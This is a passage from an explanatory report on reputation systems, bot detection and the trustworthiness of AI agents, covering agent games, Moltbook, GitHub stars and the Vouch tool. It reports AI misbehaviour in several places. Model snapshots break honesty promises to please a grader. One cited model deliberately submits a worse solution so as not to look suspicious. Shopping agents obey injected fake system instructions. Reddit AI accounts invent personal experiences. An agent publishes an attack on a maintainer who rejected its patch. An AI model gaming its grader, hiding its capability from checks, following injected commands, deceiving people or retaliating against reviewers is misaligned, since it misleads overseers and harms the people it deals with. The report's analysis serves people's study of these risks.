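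False reports make forgiveness more important. In Zhu and colleagues' games, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a partner for cooperating when the partner had refused to help, and one running on Qwen3 condemned a partner that had helped. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, which suggests that agents may be lenient raters and that their ratings could inflate as human ratings have.

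Cooperation survived some deliberate abuse. When Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and made false accusations, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers on most models. This was a mild test compared with conditions in the ERC-8004 registry on BNB Smart Chain, where 20 linked wallets wrote most of the ratings. Neither the attackers nor the cheats in RepuNet could return under new names, and nobody replaced an agent's model between rounds, so the experiments show what reputation can do when identity is already secure.

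Cooperation fell sharply when agents could post only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning for either, instead of a written message. Several models still did worse than with written messages after the prompt explained that 1 was good. Registries that collect bare numbers on different scales may therefore be of little use to agents that read them without further guidance.

### Changing the agent's mind or changing the agent

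In these games, reputation changed what agents did because the prompt gave them a goal and told them that a permanent public message might affect how others treated them. Hu and colleagues doubt that reputation can discipline an agent that feels no loss, but these agents did not need to suffer, or to remember anything beyond the text in their context, to respond to it.

The invoice agent may never see such a text. If its operator doesn't show it the ratings or tell it that customers will leave more, it has no reason to take them into account. But even if the agent knows nothing about reputation, the operator can see that business has fallen and respond by rewriting the instructions or paying for a better model. Suppose that careless work costs the agent 10% of its 150 jobs a year, or $3,000 in fees. If a better model would win that business back for an extra $5 a job, or $750 a year, the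 operator should buy it.

An agent that reads about its reputation can respond on the next job. If sales fall from 12 jobs a month to 11, an operator watching them may take a year or more to tell the drop from ordinary variation, though the operator could notice falling ratings sooner. But the operator's response doesn't depend on how a particular model reasons about the future, and it leaves a lasting change in the configuration, whereas the agent's own caution can disappear when somebody edits the prompt.

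Customers usually can't read the operator's prompt, but they write part of what the agent reads. The firm could state in its job instructions that it will check a sample of the invoices and publish the result. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest this might make some models more careful, though a single paid job is very different from a game with points.

### Learning to please the rater

An agent that cares about ratings may do a job worse to get a higher rating. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar tendency in OpenAI's o3. They used snapshots from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

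Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or its developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty.

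A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the late snapshot's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, models also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

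These results may not fully apply to customers' star ratings. The grader in the study was an automated part of training, and the researchers treated users as a separate party with separate wishes, whereas a customer who rates an agent is both user and grader. The results also cover only coding tasks and models without the safety training that a released product would have, so they don't show that an agent on sale today will flatter its customers.

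They apply more directly to an operator who trains an agent on its ratings. Even without training, an operator who keeps whichever version scores best will favour whatever pleases customers. Suppose one version of the invoice agent catches 95% of duplicate payments but asks the customer 40 awkward questions, and earns 4.6 stars. Another catches 80%, asks five questions and earns 4.8. If customers rarely discover the missed duplicates, an operator who goes by the ratings will choose the worse version.

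The 9% figure is more encouraging because the same late snapshot mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well. Ratings based on careful checks could therefore push an agent towards careful work. But an agent that knows how people check may also shape its work to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that got the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A record with a few flaws therefore doesn't prove that an agent is honest either.

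### Agents as buyers

Good sellers benefit from reputation only if buyers act on it. Zhu and colleagues also ran a market with six sellers and six buyers, all agents. Sellers chose whether to make poor products or good ones, which cost 1 point more to make. Buyers chose between an expensive customised version and a cheap standard one, or bought nothing.

| Buyer's gain | Good product | Poor product |
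|---|---|---|
| Customised | 3 | 0 |
| Standard | 2 | 1 |

If a buyer thinks the chance of a good product is *p*, the customised version is worth 3*p* on average and the standard one is worth 1 + *p*, so the customised version is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

When buyers could post reviews, DeepSeek's reasoning model made good products 99% of the time, up from 11%, and its buyers chose the customised version 95% of the time, up from 8%. With o4-mini, reviews hardly changed quality, which was already above 80%, but customised purchases rose from 27% to 72%, apparently because reviews helped buyers recognise the good sellers. Kimi-K2's buyers relied less on reviews, choosing the customised version only 38% of the time even though its sellers made good products 99% of the time. Part of that gap may come from early rounds, when buyers had few reviews to read.

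Buyers in real markets also meet sellers who lie about themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. In one set of tests, a business added false claims to its own description, either fake credentials, such as a Michelin guide listing, or invented reviews and customer numbers. Other versions contained prompt injections, such as a fake system instruction to always choose that business.

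| Shopping agent's model | Fake credentials and reviews | Injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often won all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments to the dishonest business | Often won all the payments |
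| Qwen3-4B | More payments to the dishonest business | Often won all the payments |

An agent can resist fake reviews without being good at judging reviews in general. No genuine ratings built up in this market, so an agent that ignored every claim would have passed the test as easily as one that could tell true claims from false ones. There is some reason to suspect that the models ignored claims, because when several businesses made offers, every model strongly preferred whichever arrived first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. A seller facing such buyers would gain more from replying quickly than from years of good work. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

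When the researchers lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, even though an agent could read thousands of reviews in the time a person takes to read ten.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones probably resist crude fakes better, since the strongest models in the test did. It is harder to guess whether they compare offers properly, because the preference for the first offer was no weaker in the more capable models. Either way, a principal can instruct a shopping agent to collect at least three offers and check each seller's record before paying.

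The record may still be false. A claim in a restaurant's own description invites suspicion, and an agent can check it against the Michelin guide. Invented ratings in a public registry are harder to catch because reading them more carefully doesn't help. The agent would also have to check payments and funding.

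## What bot detection research shows about judging accounts by behaviour

Since about 2009, bot researchers have used accounts' public histories to work out who or what is running them. Most of their research concerns bots on Twitter (now X), meaning accounts that software runs wholly or partly. An agent that looks into a seller's payments and funding is doing a small version of the same work.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

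A typical detector is trained on accounts, often thousands of them, that people have labelled "human" or "bot". A program turns each account's history into numbers called features, which may include the account's age, its posts per day, the gaps between posts, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and how much its text repeats itself. A classifier then learns which combinations of features are more common among the bots. It might learn, for example, that accounts less than a month old with more than 100 posts a day are usually bots. The classifier then gives each new account a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to treat the account as a bot.

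The best-known detector is Botometer, which Indiana University launched in 2014 as BotOrNot and which used more than 1,000 features. *Botometer 101* (2022) reports that it was handling about 250,000 queries a day. It fetched each account's data from Twitter, which announced in early 2023 that free access would end on 9 February, as reported in Popular Science's *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts*. Its successor, Botometer X, serves archived scores based on data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. An account opened in 2025 therefore has no archived score, and an older account's score may reflect the behaviour of a previous owner. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves.

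### Bots that passed for people

The early detectors worked well on crude bots. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, studied three groups of a newer kind. In the first, almost 1,000 accounts promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations or songs a day. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted the post within minutes. The second group advertised a phone app, and the third advertised products on Amazon.

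When the researchers checked years later, Twitter had suspended less than 5% of each group, compared with 99% of a set of simple scam bots. Suspension seemed to depend on how an account behaved, not on its age. The researchers also paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, after testing that they could recognise ordinary bots. These users correctly labelled 92% of the genuine accounts and 91% of the older bots, but only 24% of the new ones. BotOrNot found 95% of the Amazon bots and 21% of the Rome bots, so its success with one group was a poor guide to its success with another.

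A method that compared accounts with each other did much better. It represented each account's actions as a string of symbols and looked for long sequences that many accounts shared, which identified 97% of the Rome bots. The test somewhat favoured this method, because the researchers had also compared accounts with each other when deciding which were bots.

### Why half of the flagged accounts can be human

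During the negotiations over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the company said that fewer than 5% of the users it counted for advertising were bots, and Musk said the share was much higher. Suppose that exactly 5% of accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of bots (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of humans (its specificity). Among 10,000 accounts, it will flag 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 humans. It classifies almost 95% of the accounts correctly, but 51% of those it flags are human.

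If *b* is the share of bots, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*))

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on *b*.

| Share of bots | Bots flagged per 10,000 accounts | Humans flagged per 10,000 accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
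| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 24% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of bots and humans, as in the first row. If only 5% of accounts are bots, a detector would have to clear about 99.5% of humans to keep them to 10% of flagged accounts.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured how often an earlier version of Botometer misclassified accounts. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Most should have been easy cases, such as members of Congress, members of the German parliament, and bots that described themselves as bots. They flagged accounts using a threshold from an earlier study of German politics, and weighted the results to represent a population with 15% bots. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots,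 and Botometer missed 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were all German politicians, the share of flagged accounts that were bots fell to 24%.

Botometer's developers suggested that some of the politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians above the threshold and found signs of automation in only one, who had linked a Facebook page to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly posted, so the tool had little activity to analyse.

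The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27% of the self-described bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. Which accounts a study counted as bots could therefore depend on the day it collected the scores. A later version of Botometer performed better, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought the problems with language and changing scores remained.

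### What the benchmarks were measuring

Published bot detectors often scored close to 100% on standard test data. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found that a few yes-or-no questions scored nearly as well as the sophisticated models, and they attributed the high scores to how the data was collected and labelled.

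In a popular dataset that includes the accounts from the Rome study, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98% of accounts correctly. The humans in the dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose researchers had found them by looking for people who mentioned earthquakes. The rule was nearly as accurate as the best neural network, even though tweeting about earthquakes has nothing to do with being human.

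In another dataset, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published result. Its builders had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In a third dataset, an account's creation date was an important clue. Its builders had spent about eight months attracting spammers with decoy accounts, and few of the spam accounts they caught had existed for more than a month beforehand, perhaps because Twitter kept removing them. A detector trained on those data would learn to classify old accounts as genuine, which is unreliable because merchants sell old accounts.

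Hays and colleagues then trained a classifier on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. Guessing would have scored 50% on their measure, which gives bots and humans equal weight. The classifier scored between 52% and 62% in seven of the ten tests. It scored between 77% and 84% in the other three, where the test data overlapped with the training data or was collected using similar methods.

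Adding more data of the same kind should therefore help less than hoped. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) describes a detector trained on 15 datasets to better detect unfamiliar bots, but 14 of them date from 2020 or earlier.

### Accounts run by language models

The first well-documented network of bots using a modern language model was discovered because its operator carelessly let some bots post ChatGPT's refusals, which often began with the phrase "as an AI language model". In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, most appeared to be people quoting ChatGPT, but some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three dubious news sites. The researchers followed those links to 1,140 accounts, which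 they named "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, and they posted a believable mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Botometer caught almost none of them at the usual threshold. But their connections distinguished them, because they followed each other in a dense cluster and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase.

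Yang and Menczer also tried to recognise the bots by their writing, using a classifier that OpenAI had released and has since withdrawn. It separated bots from humans fairly well on a test set with equal numbers of each. With the same threshold, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, but when they inspected the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Some people had received high scores for very short tweets such as "thank you" and "amen".

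Newer text detectors are better, but their accuracy still drops on unfamiliar material. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. Given one real and one generated message, their best detector gave the generated one the higher score 97% of the time. On messages from fox8, it did so 72% of the time, compared with 54% to 62% for existing detectors. Averaging over many messages from one account can improve accuracy further. People are not a reliable alternative. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which they recognised AI text only 50% to 52% of the time.

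Researchers still test new detectors on fox8. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports better results than 11 other detectors on fox8 and one other dataset made for language model bots. But fox8's operator used an early version of ChatGPT and forgot to delete its refusals, so detecting fox8 accounts is weak evidence that a detector would catch a careful operator using a current model.

Bots that learn from being caught are even harder to detect. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bots. The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error, gaining points for influencing people and losing points when an automatic detector suspended an account. Detectors trained on the standard datasets classified 39% to 56% of accounts correctly, roughly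 what guessing would achieve, and one of them labelled every account a bot.

Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part and could report accounts they suspected. Their combined reports were 65% accurate, which was better than the detectors, but missed 38 of the 80 bots. Participants did not improve over the five days, perhaps because nobody told them whether their reports were correct, just as customers who never discover an agent's mistakes can't learn to spot them. The people and the software agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

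Accounts reported by more people were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of accounts with one report and 63% of those with two. Giving more weight to reporters with a good record improved the results further, but La Gatta and colleagues measured those records on the same accounts, which would make the method look more accurate than it is. Retraining the detectors on bots from the experiment helped a great deal, but a platform can do this only after identifying some of a campaign's bots.

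### From single accounts to groups

A thousand accounts working for the same operator usually have to share some behaviour, even though the operator can make any one of them look like almost any person. Both the Rome bots and fox8 were hard to recognise individually but much easier to spot as a group. Researchers therefore began to look for accounts that retweet the same posts, use the same hashtags or are active at the same moments more often than independent people would.

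In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of this kind with a new one. The new method divides an account's history into sessions, measures how much its behaviour changes between them, and looks for accounts with a similar pattern of changes. They tested all four methods on fox8 and on 32 influence campaigns that Twitter had identified. The scores combine the share of flagged accounts that belong to the network with the share of the network that the method finds. A perfect score is 1.

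| What the method compares | Score on fox8 | Average score on 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets of the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Use of the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Timing of activity | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The retweet method was almost perfect on fox8 but scored zero on nine of the campaigns, some of which employed real people and used a wider range of tactics. The new method was more consistent, but it had the advantage of learning from labelled accounts. The researchers held back only one account at a time, so the method had already seen others from the same campaign. The patterns differed between campaigns, so the results don't show that it would detect a new campaign.

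Language models weaken some of these signals. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts no longer need to repeat each other's words, because a model can phrase every message differently at no extra cost. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) warns of "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, and work across several platforms with little supervision. Detectors look for similarities too strong to be accidental, and such a swarm could avoid producing many of these. The warning is largely a forecast, but the paper still recommends constant monitoring because it would make manipulation more expensive even if it could not prevent it.

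Looking for groups also creates many more chances to be wrong. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a detector that wrongly links one in a million pairs of independent accounts will still link about 50 innocent pairs. People also don't act as independently as this calculation assumes. Fans of a band, members of a union or residents of a flooded town may all share the same post within minutes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that people often converge on the same behaviour without planning to, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that real grassroots campaigns can be hard to tell from fake ones.

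A platform that mistakes a real community for a coordinated network can silence the whole community at once. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, warns that tools for suppressing coordinated behaviour could be turned against minorities. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly that they have flagged an account for coordination, and to have a way to correct mistakes. If a platform raises its threshold for flagging coordination to avoid these mistakes, it will miss more fake communities.

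### What carries over to declared agents

Bot detectors try to determine whether software runs an account. The invoice agent is already identified as software on its page, and the firm wants to know whether the agent will do the job properly without taking the firm's money. Many of the usual clues, such as posting at four in the morning, replying within a second and writing like a language model, are useless here because they are all normal for an honest agent.

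Some clues have the opposite meaning for AI agents. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that human accounts usually change moderately over time, while some bots hardly change at all, so very steady behaviour is a reason to suspect a social media account. The same steadiness is welcome in an agent that checks invoices, because it suggests that the operator hasn't replaced the configuration that earned the ratings.

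*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) shows how the old signals become harder to interpret when the accounts belong to AI agents. The study looked for "puppets", or inauthentic accounts under coordinated control, among 174,458 AI agents on a social platform. It flagged any agent that showed at least one of four signals, which came to 66% of the total. The researchers inspected 200 flagged accounts and judged 94% to be puppets. But the most common signal, which applied to 98,504 agents, was posting at least three times in a row less than a second apart. Posting that fast is good evidence that no person was approving each post, but many honest agents also post without approval. It is much weaker evidence that several accounts have the same operator. Only 27 agents triggered the signal for posting in step with others.

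Similarity between accounts is generally weaker evidence of a shared operator when the accounts belong to agents. If two human accounts post nearly identical reviews on Twitter, the same person may well be behind both. Agents with different operators may also produce nearly identical reviews, because they run on the same model and their operators used the same template. Shared funding is also weaker evidence when many wallets draw on one exchange.

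The base rate problem also applies to agents. Suppose that 5% of the agents offering to do a $200,000 job would steal the money, and that a screening tool rejects 90% of the thieves and 5% of the honest agents. As with the bots, about half of the agents it rejects will be honest, so a rejection would be poor grounds for accusing anyone. But only 0.55% of the agents that pass will be thieves, and the firm's expected loss falls from $10,000 to about $1,100. The firm loses little by turning away an honest agent if there are others to choose from, but the agent's operator loses a job, and could lose the whole business if every customer uses the same tool.

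That calculation depends on the tool still catching 90% of the thieves. If thieves learn what it checks and it catches only 20%, the expected loss rises back to about $8,500. An agent that waits for a large job before stealing would pass as easily as an honest one. Publishing the marketplace's criteria makes it easier for thieves to adapt, but it also lets honest operators see why they were rejected and appeal.

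Bad labels are as big a risk. A marketplace might train a tool on 500 agents that it banned for fraud and 500 that belong to well-known companies. The tool could score well by learning to recognise those companies, as the Twitter classifier did with verified users, and then reject honest newcomers. The banned agents would also be the ones whose customers complained, so the tool would learn little about unreported fraud. A fairer test would train it on agents from one marketplace and try it on agents from another, or on frauds discovered after the training data ended.

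Changes in behaviour are still worth watching for. If the invoice agent suddenly takes twice as long over each job, or starts asking for access it never needed before, its operator may have changed the model, sold the account or lost control of it. The firm should ask the operator for an explanation, and perhaps test the agent again before giving it more access.

The firm can test the agent directly, whereas the bot researchers mostly had to watch from outside and often could not confirm whether an account was a bot. The firm can give the agent 200 old invoices that contain ten known duplicate payments and count how many it finds. The result is a reliable measure of how well the agent does that kind of work, but weak evidence about whether it would steal.

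## Agents that post and contribute code

A firm can test an agent before using it, but people who encounter one on a forum or receive a patch from one usually have only its history to judge it by. In 2025 and 2026, several agents' histories drew enough attention that researchers and journalists investigated what was behind them.

### Moltbook's agents and their points

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watched. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use its owner's computer and messaging apps. Visitors could see each agent's posts, followers and "karma", a reputation score based on votes. Within days the site reported 1.5 million agents. Agents discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion, and many observers took this as a sign of how AI agents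 behave without human direction.

*Hacking Moltbook*, an investigation by the security company Wiz, reports that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could use a loop to register an unlimited number of agents, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending a simple web request. Moltbook had also left its database open. Until the site fixed this on 1 February, anyone who found the open database could take over any account or rewrite any post, so the votes and karma from those days are also in doubt. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

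Karma turned out to measure very little. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000 points. The paper concludes that the highest scores came from outside the voting system. Some may date from when the database was open.

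Ordinary agents' scores weren't much more informative. More than half of all posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and longer posts got barely more upvotes than short ones. Downvotes came to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they are typically 10% to 20% of all votes. Voting was probably rare because OpenClaw agents worked through a checklist that they fetched from Moltbook every 30 minutes, and for much of the period voting was not an explicit step. An agent's lack of downvotes was therefore not evidence that others approved of it.

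Agents with more karma still got more attention. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 points drew a response 95.8% of the time, and an author's karma was the best predictor of a response that Zerhoudi and colleagues measured. Popular posts also earn karma, so the attention may be partly a cause of high karma.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) calls karma a "robust indicator of agent-native trust" and reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001) in their own data. Even at the higher figure, karma would account for only about 18% of the variation in follower numbers. Both correlations compare one measure of popularity with another, so neither shows whether an agent did what it promised.

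### How much people steered the agents

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of agents' posts to estimate how many were acting on their own. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should make the intervals uneven. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of its intervals by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one that leaves gaps of one, one, one and thirteen hours has the same mean but scores about 1.3.

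Li classifies 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). Li also traced six of the stories that made Moltbook famous, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The timing test is weaker than these figures suggest, because software can post irregularly too. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting, and found that 99 had very uneven timing, with bursts far too fast for a person to have typed. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that people's agents came back first. But Li also reports that the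 share of autonomous agents jumped to 47.9% over the first few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents coming back before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

Other evidence points to a large human role. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found activity peaking during North American and European business hours. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that each agent follows files in which its owner sets its beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent can therefore post on a perfectly regular schedule and still say what its owner wants. Some owners' files constrain agents more tightly than others, so there may be no clear line between autonomous and steered agents.

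The clearest case of manipulation involved four accounts that wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the second comment typically came 12 seconds after the first. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, so anyone comparing only the wording would probably have missed the connection.

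Moltbook has since moved towards counting the people behind its agents. In February it added a puzzle that language models solve faster than humans, although a person can pass the puzzle to a model. On 10 March Meta announced that it was buying the site (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). Within a week, according to Digital Today, new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do. Meta also cancelled every agent's access key and required human verification before issuing a new one, according to a post quoted by the blogger Michael Tsai. In June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000, or 7%, were "human-verified". It was still running in late 2026.

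### Earning people's respect on Reddit

Moltbook's votes came mostly from software, but on Reddit's r/changemyview, people gave credit to accounts without knowing that AI ran them. Users of this forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose comment changes the poster's mind receives a "delta", and the forum shows each user's total beside their name.

Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there, which earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives the number of accounts as 13, while a 404 Media article reposted by Administrata gives it as 34. The figures are compatible because Reddit's spam filters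 had hidden 21 of the 34 accounts from other users. The remaining 13 continued to collect deltas.

These deltas came from separate people who had read the comments, a condition that most ratings of agents on blockchains don't meet. They accurately showed that the comments persuaded people, but not that the writer was sincere. Some comments described invented personal experiences, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. A high delta count is no evidence against this kind of deception, which may even help an account earn deltas.

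The moderators objected mainly that nobody had agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they called the experiment unauthorised and said that people do not come to the forum "to be experimented upon". The researchers replied that their university's ethics committee had reviewed the work and that asking for consent in advance was impractical. Their argument about consent was reasonable, because users who knew they were arguing with an AI might have responded differently. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone, by using an archive of the forum's posts. An archive can't show how people respond to an AI in a live argument, so the dispute is partly about whether learning this justified deceiving people who were discussing personal matters.

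Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands, according to 404 Media. The university began an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, as reported in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

### An agent that attacked its reviewer

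In open-source software, strangers propose changes and volunteer maintainers decide which to accept. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile had a suspicious row of crustacean emoji of the kind associated with OpenClaw. According to PC Gamer, Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The account then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

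Shambaugh had correctly identified the account as an agent's, but he could not have predicted the attack from its profile. A list of accepted patches would not have helped either, because it shows whether an agent's code works, not how the agent behaves after a rejection. The blog post doesn't show how much a person steered the agent, and 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent.

The dispute suggests that ratings of agents could inflate as ratings of people have, because this agent could make a rejection unpleasant for its reviewer. It also risked little, since its operator can abandon the account, while the attack can keep appearing in searches for a maintainer who works under a real name. Ars Technica then made matters worse by covering the story with quotes that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The publication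 later admitted the mistake.

### Stars and quick patches

GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, lets users give a project a star without showing that they have run the code or even looked at it. Developers often treat the number of stars as a sign that others have found the code useful. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 projects with fake star campaigns, which involved about 301,000 accounts. Some campaigns aimed to make a project look popular, and others promoted spam or malware.

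An accepted patch is better evidence, because a maintainer has examined it, but an agent can collect many of them quickly. Suppose an agent sends spelling corrections and other minor fixes to 200 projects in a week, and one in ten accepts. Its profile would show 20 genuine contributions, each accepted by a different project. A maintainer at another project might take this for the record of an experienced developer, although no one had trusted the agent with more than a small change. The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years on one project, but an agent could build a record at many projects at once, so the time required would deter an attacker much less.

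### Vouching, limits and disclosure

Mitchell Hashimoto, an open-source developer, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the effort of writing a patch used to keep out most people who did not understand the code, but AI tools have removed this barrier. In a project that uses Vouch, people can contribute only if a trusted contributor has vouched for them. Contributors can also block someone by "denouncing" them. Each project decides whom to vouch for and how (Hashimoto, quoted in Willison, 2026).

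With Vouch, as with the methods that measure trust from a customer's own position, an operator gains nothing from a thousand extra accounts until someone the project trusts mistakenly vouches for one. This makes it harder for newcomers who don't know anyone on the project to contribute. Vouch also offers little protection against a patient attacker, since by 2022 XZ's maintainer would gladly have vouched for Jia Tan.

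Projects can also share their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This would help newcomers who are known elsewhere, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of a public score. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by the developer rosslazer, describes combining all the lists into one score per person, with more weight given to vouches from projects with many stars. Rosslazer hopes projects will use the score to approve contributors automatically. An attacker could then create a project, buy stars for it and use it to vouch for the attacker's agents. Maintainers would be safer accepting vouches only from a few projects whose maintainers they know.

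Published accounts of Vouch describe how it works but don't measure whether projects that use it receive fewer bad patches. There is some evidence on limits from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the site's instructions and found that agents' behaviour changed at once when the site imposed a posting limit or a content filter. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. So a code project would do better to have its software reject an account's third open patch than to ask agents to be considerate. But a limit of two open patches per account still allows 176 from someone with 88 accounts, so it works best alongside vouching or a check on who owns each account.

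Disclosure rules depend more on honesty. The Reddit forum and matplotlib both had rules against what the AI accounts did, but neither rule prevented it. Matplotlib's rule was still useful because it let Shambaugh close the pull request without a long argument about the code. A complete ban also gives operators a reason to hide that their agents are AI. If a project instead required operators to name the agent and a responsible person, and still considered the patch, they would have less to lose by being honest. A project short of reviewers may reasonably prefer the ban.

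### XBOW and reports that others could check

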